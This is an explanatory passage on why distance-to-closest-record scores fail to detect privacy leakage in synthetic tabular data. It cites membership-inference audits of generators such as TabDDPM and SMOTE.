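Suppose that 10 of 10,000 synthetic rows are exact copies of real patients' records, and the training/holdout split is 80/20. The expected share of rows nearer to the training table rises from 80% to 80.02%. The standard error is at least 0.4 percentage points, so nobody would notice the increase, even though ten patients' records have been published. The mean distance also changes very little. A table with 4% exact copies can pass the percentile test if its other rows are somewhat further from the training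 data than real rows are.

Privacy auditors look for this kind of leakage one record at a time, using the synthetic data, or sometimes the model itself, to try to work out whether a given record was in the training table. Yao and colleagues audited three older generators on three tables. In seven of the nine combinations, every synthetic table passed the percentile test and two related ones. Yet for some records, the audit had an AUROC above 0.8, where guessing gives 0.5.

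Yao and colleagues picked the 100 records most likely to be vulnerable in each table, so those results describe the worst cases. When they audited every training record for one generator on the Adult dataset, the AUROC was at least 0.6 for 20% of the records, so the leakage wasn't limited to outliers.

For two diffusion models, the correlations between mean DCR and the audit's success ranged from −0.03 to 0.47. A useful privacy score would have a clearly negative correlation, because greater distance is supposed to mean less leakage. Each correlation was computed from only ten trained models, so even 0.47 could be chance.

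A synthetic row can also leak information without closely copying a whole training row. If only one person in the training table has a certain rare occupation, a synthetic row with that occupation can reveal that the person was included, even if every other column differs.

Ward, Wang and Cheng (2025), in *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks*, likewise argue that table generators overfit in particular regions and that similarity scores don't measure privacy risk. They cite earlier work in which TabDDPM heavily replicated the records of certain demographic groups in the Adult table. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, TabDDPM's share on that table was 68.0%, barely above the expected 67%. The two studies trained the model separately, so the copying may have differed, but an average so close to its ideal value doesn't rule out such copying. The share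 does give a clear warning for SMOTE, and Li and colleagues also cite a 2026 audit by Ganev and colleagues on reconstructing real records from SMOTE's output.
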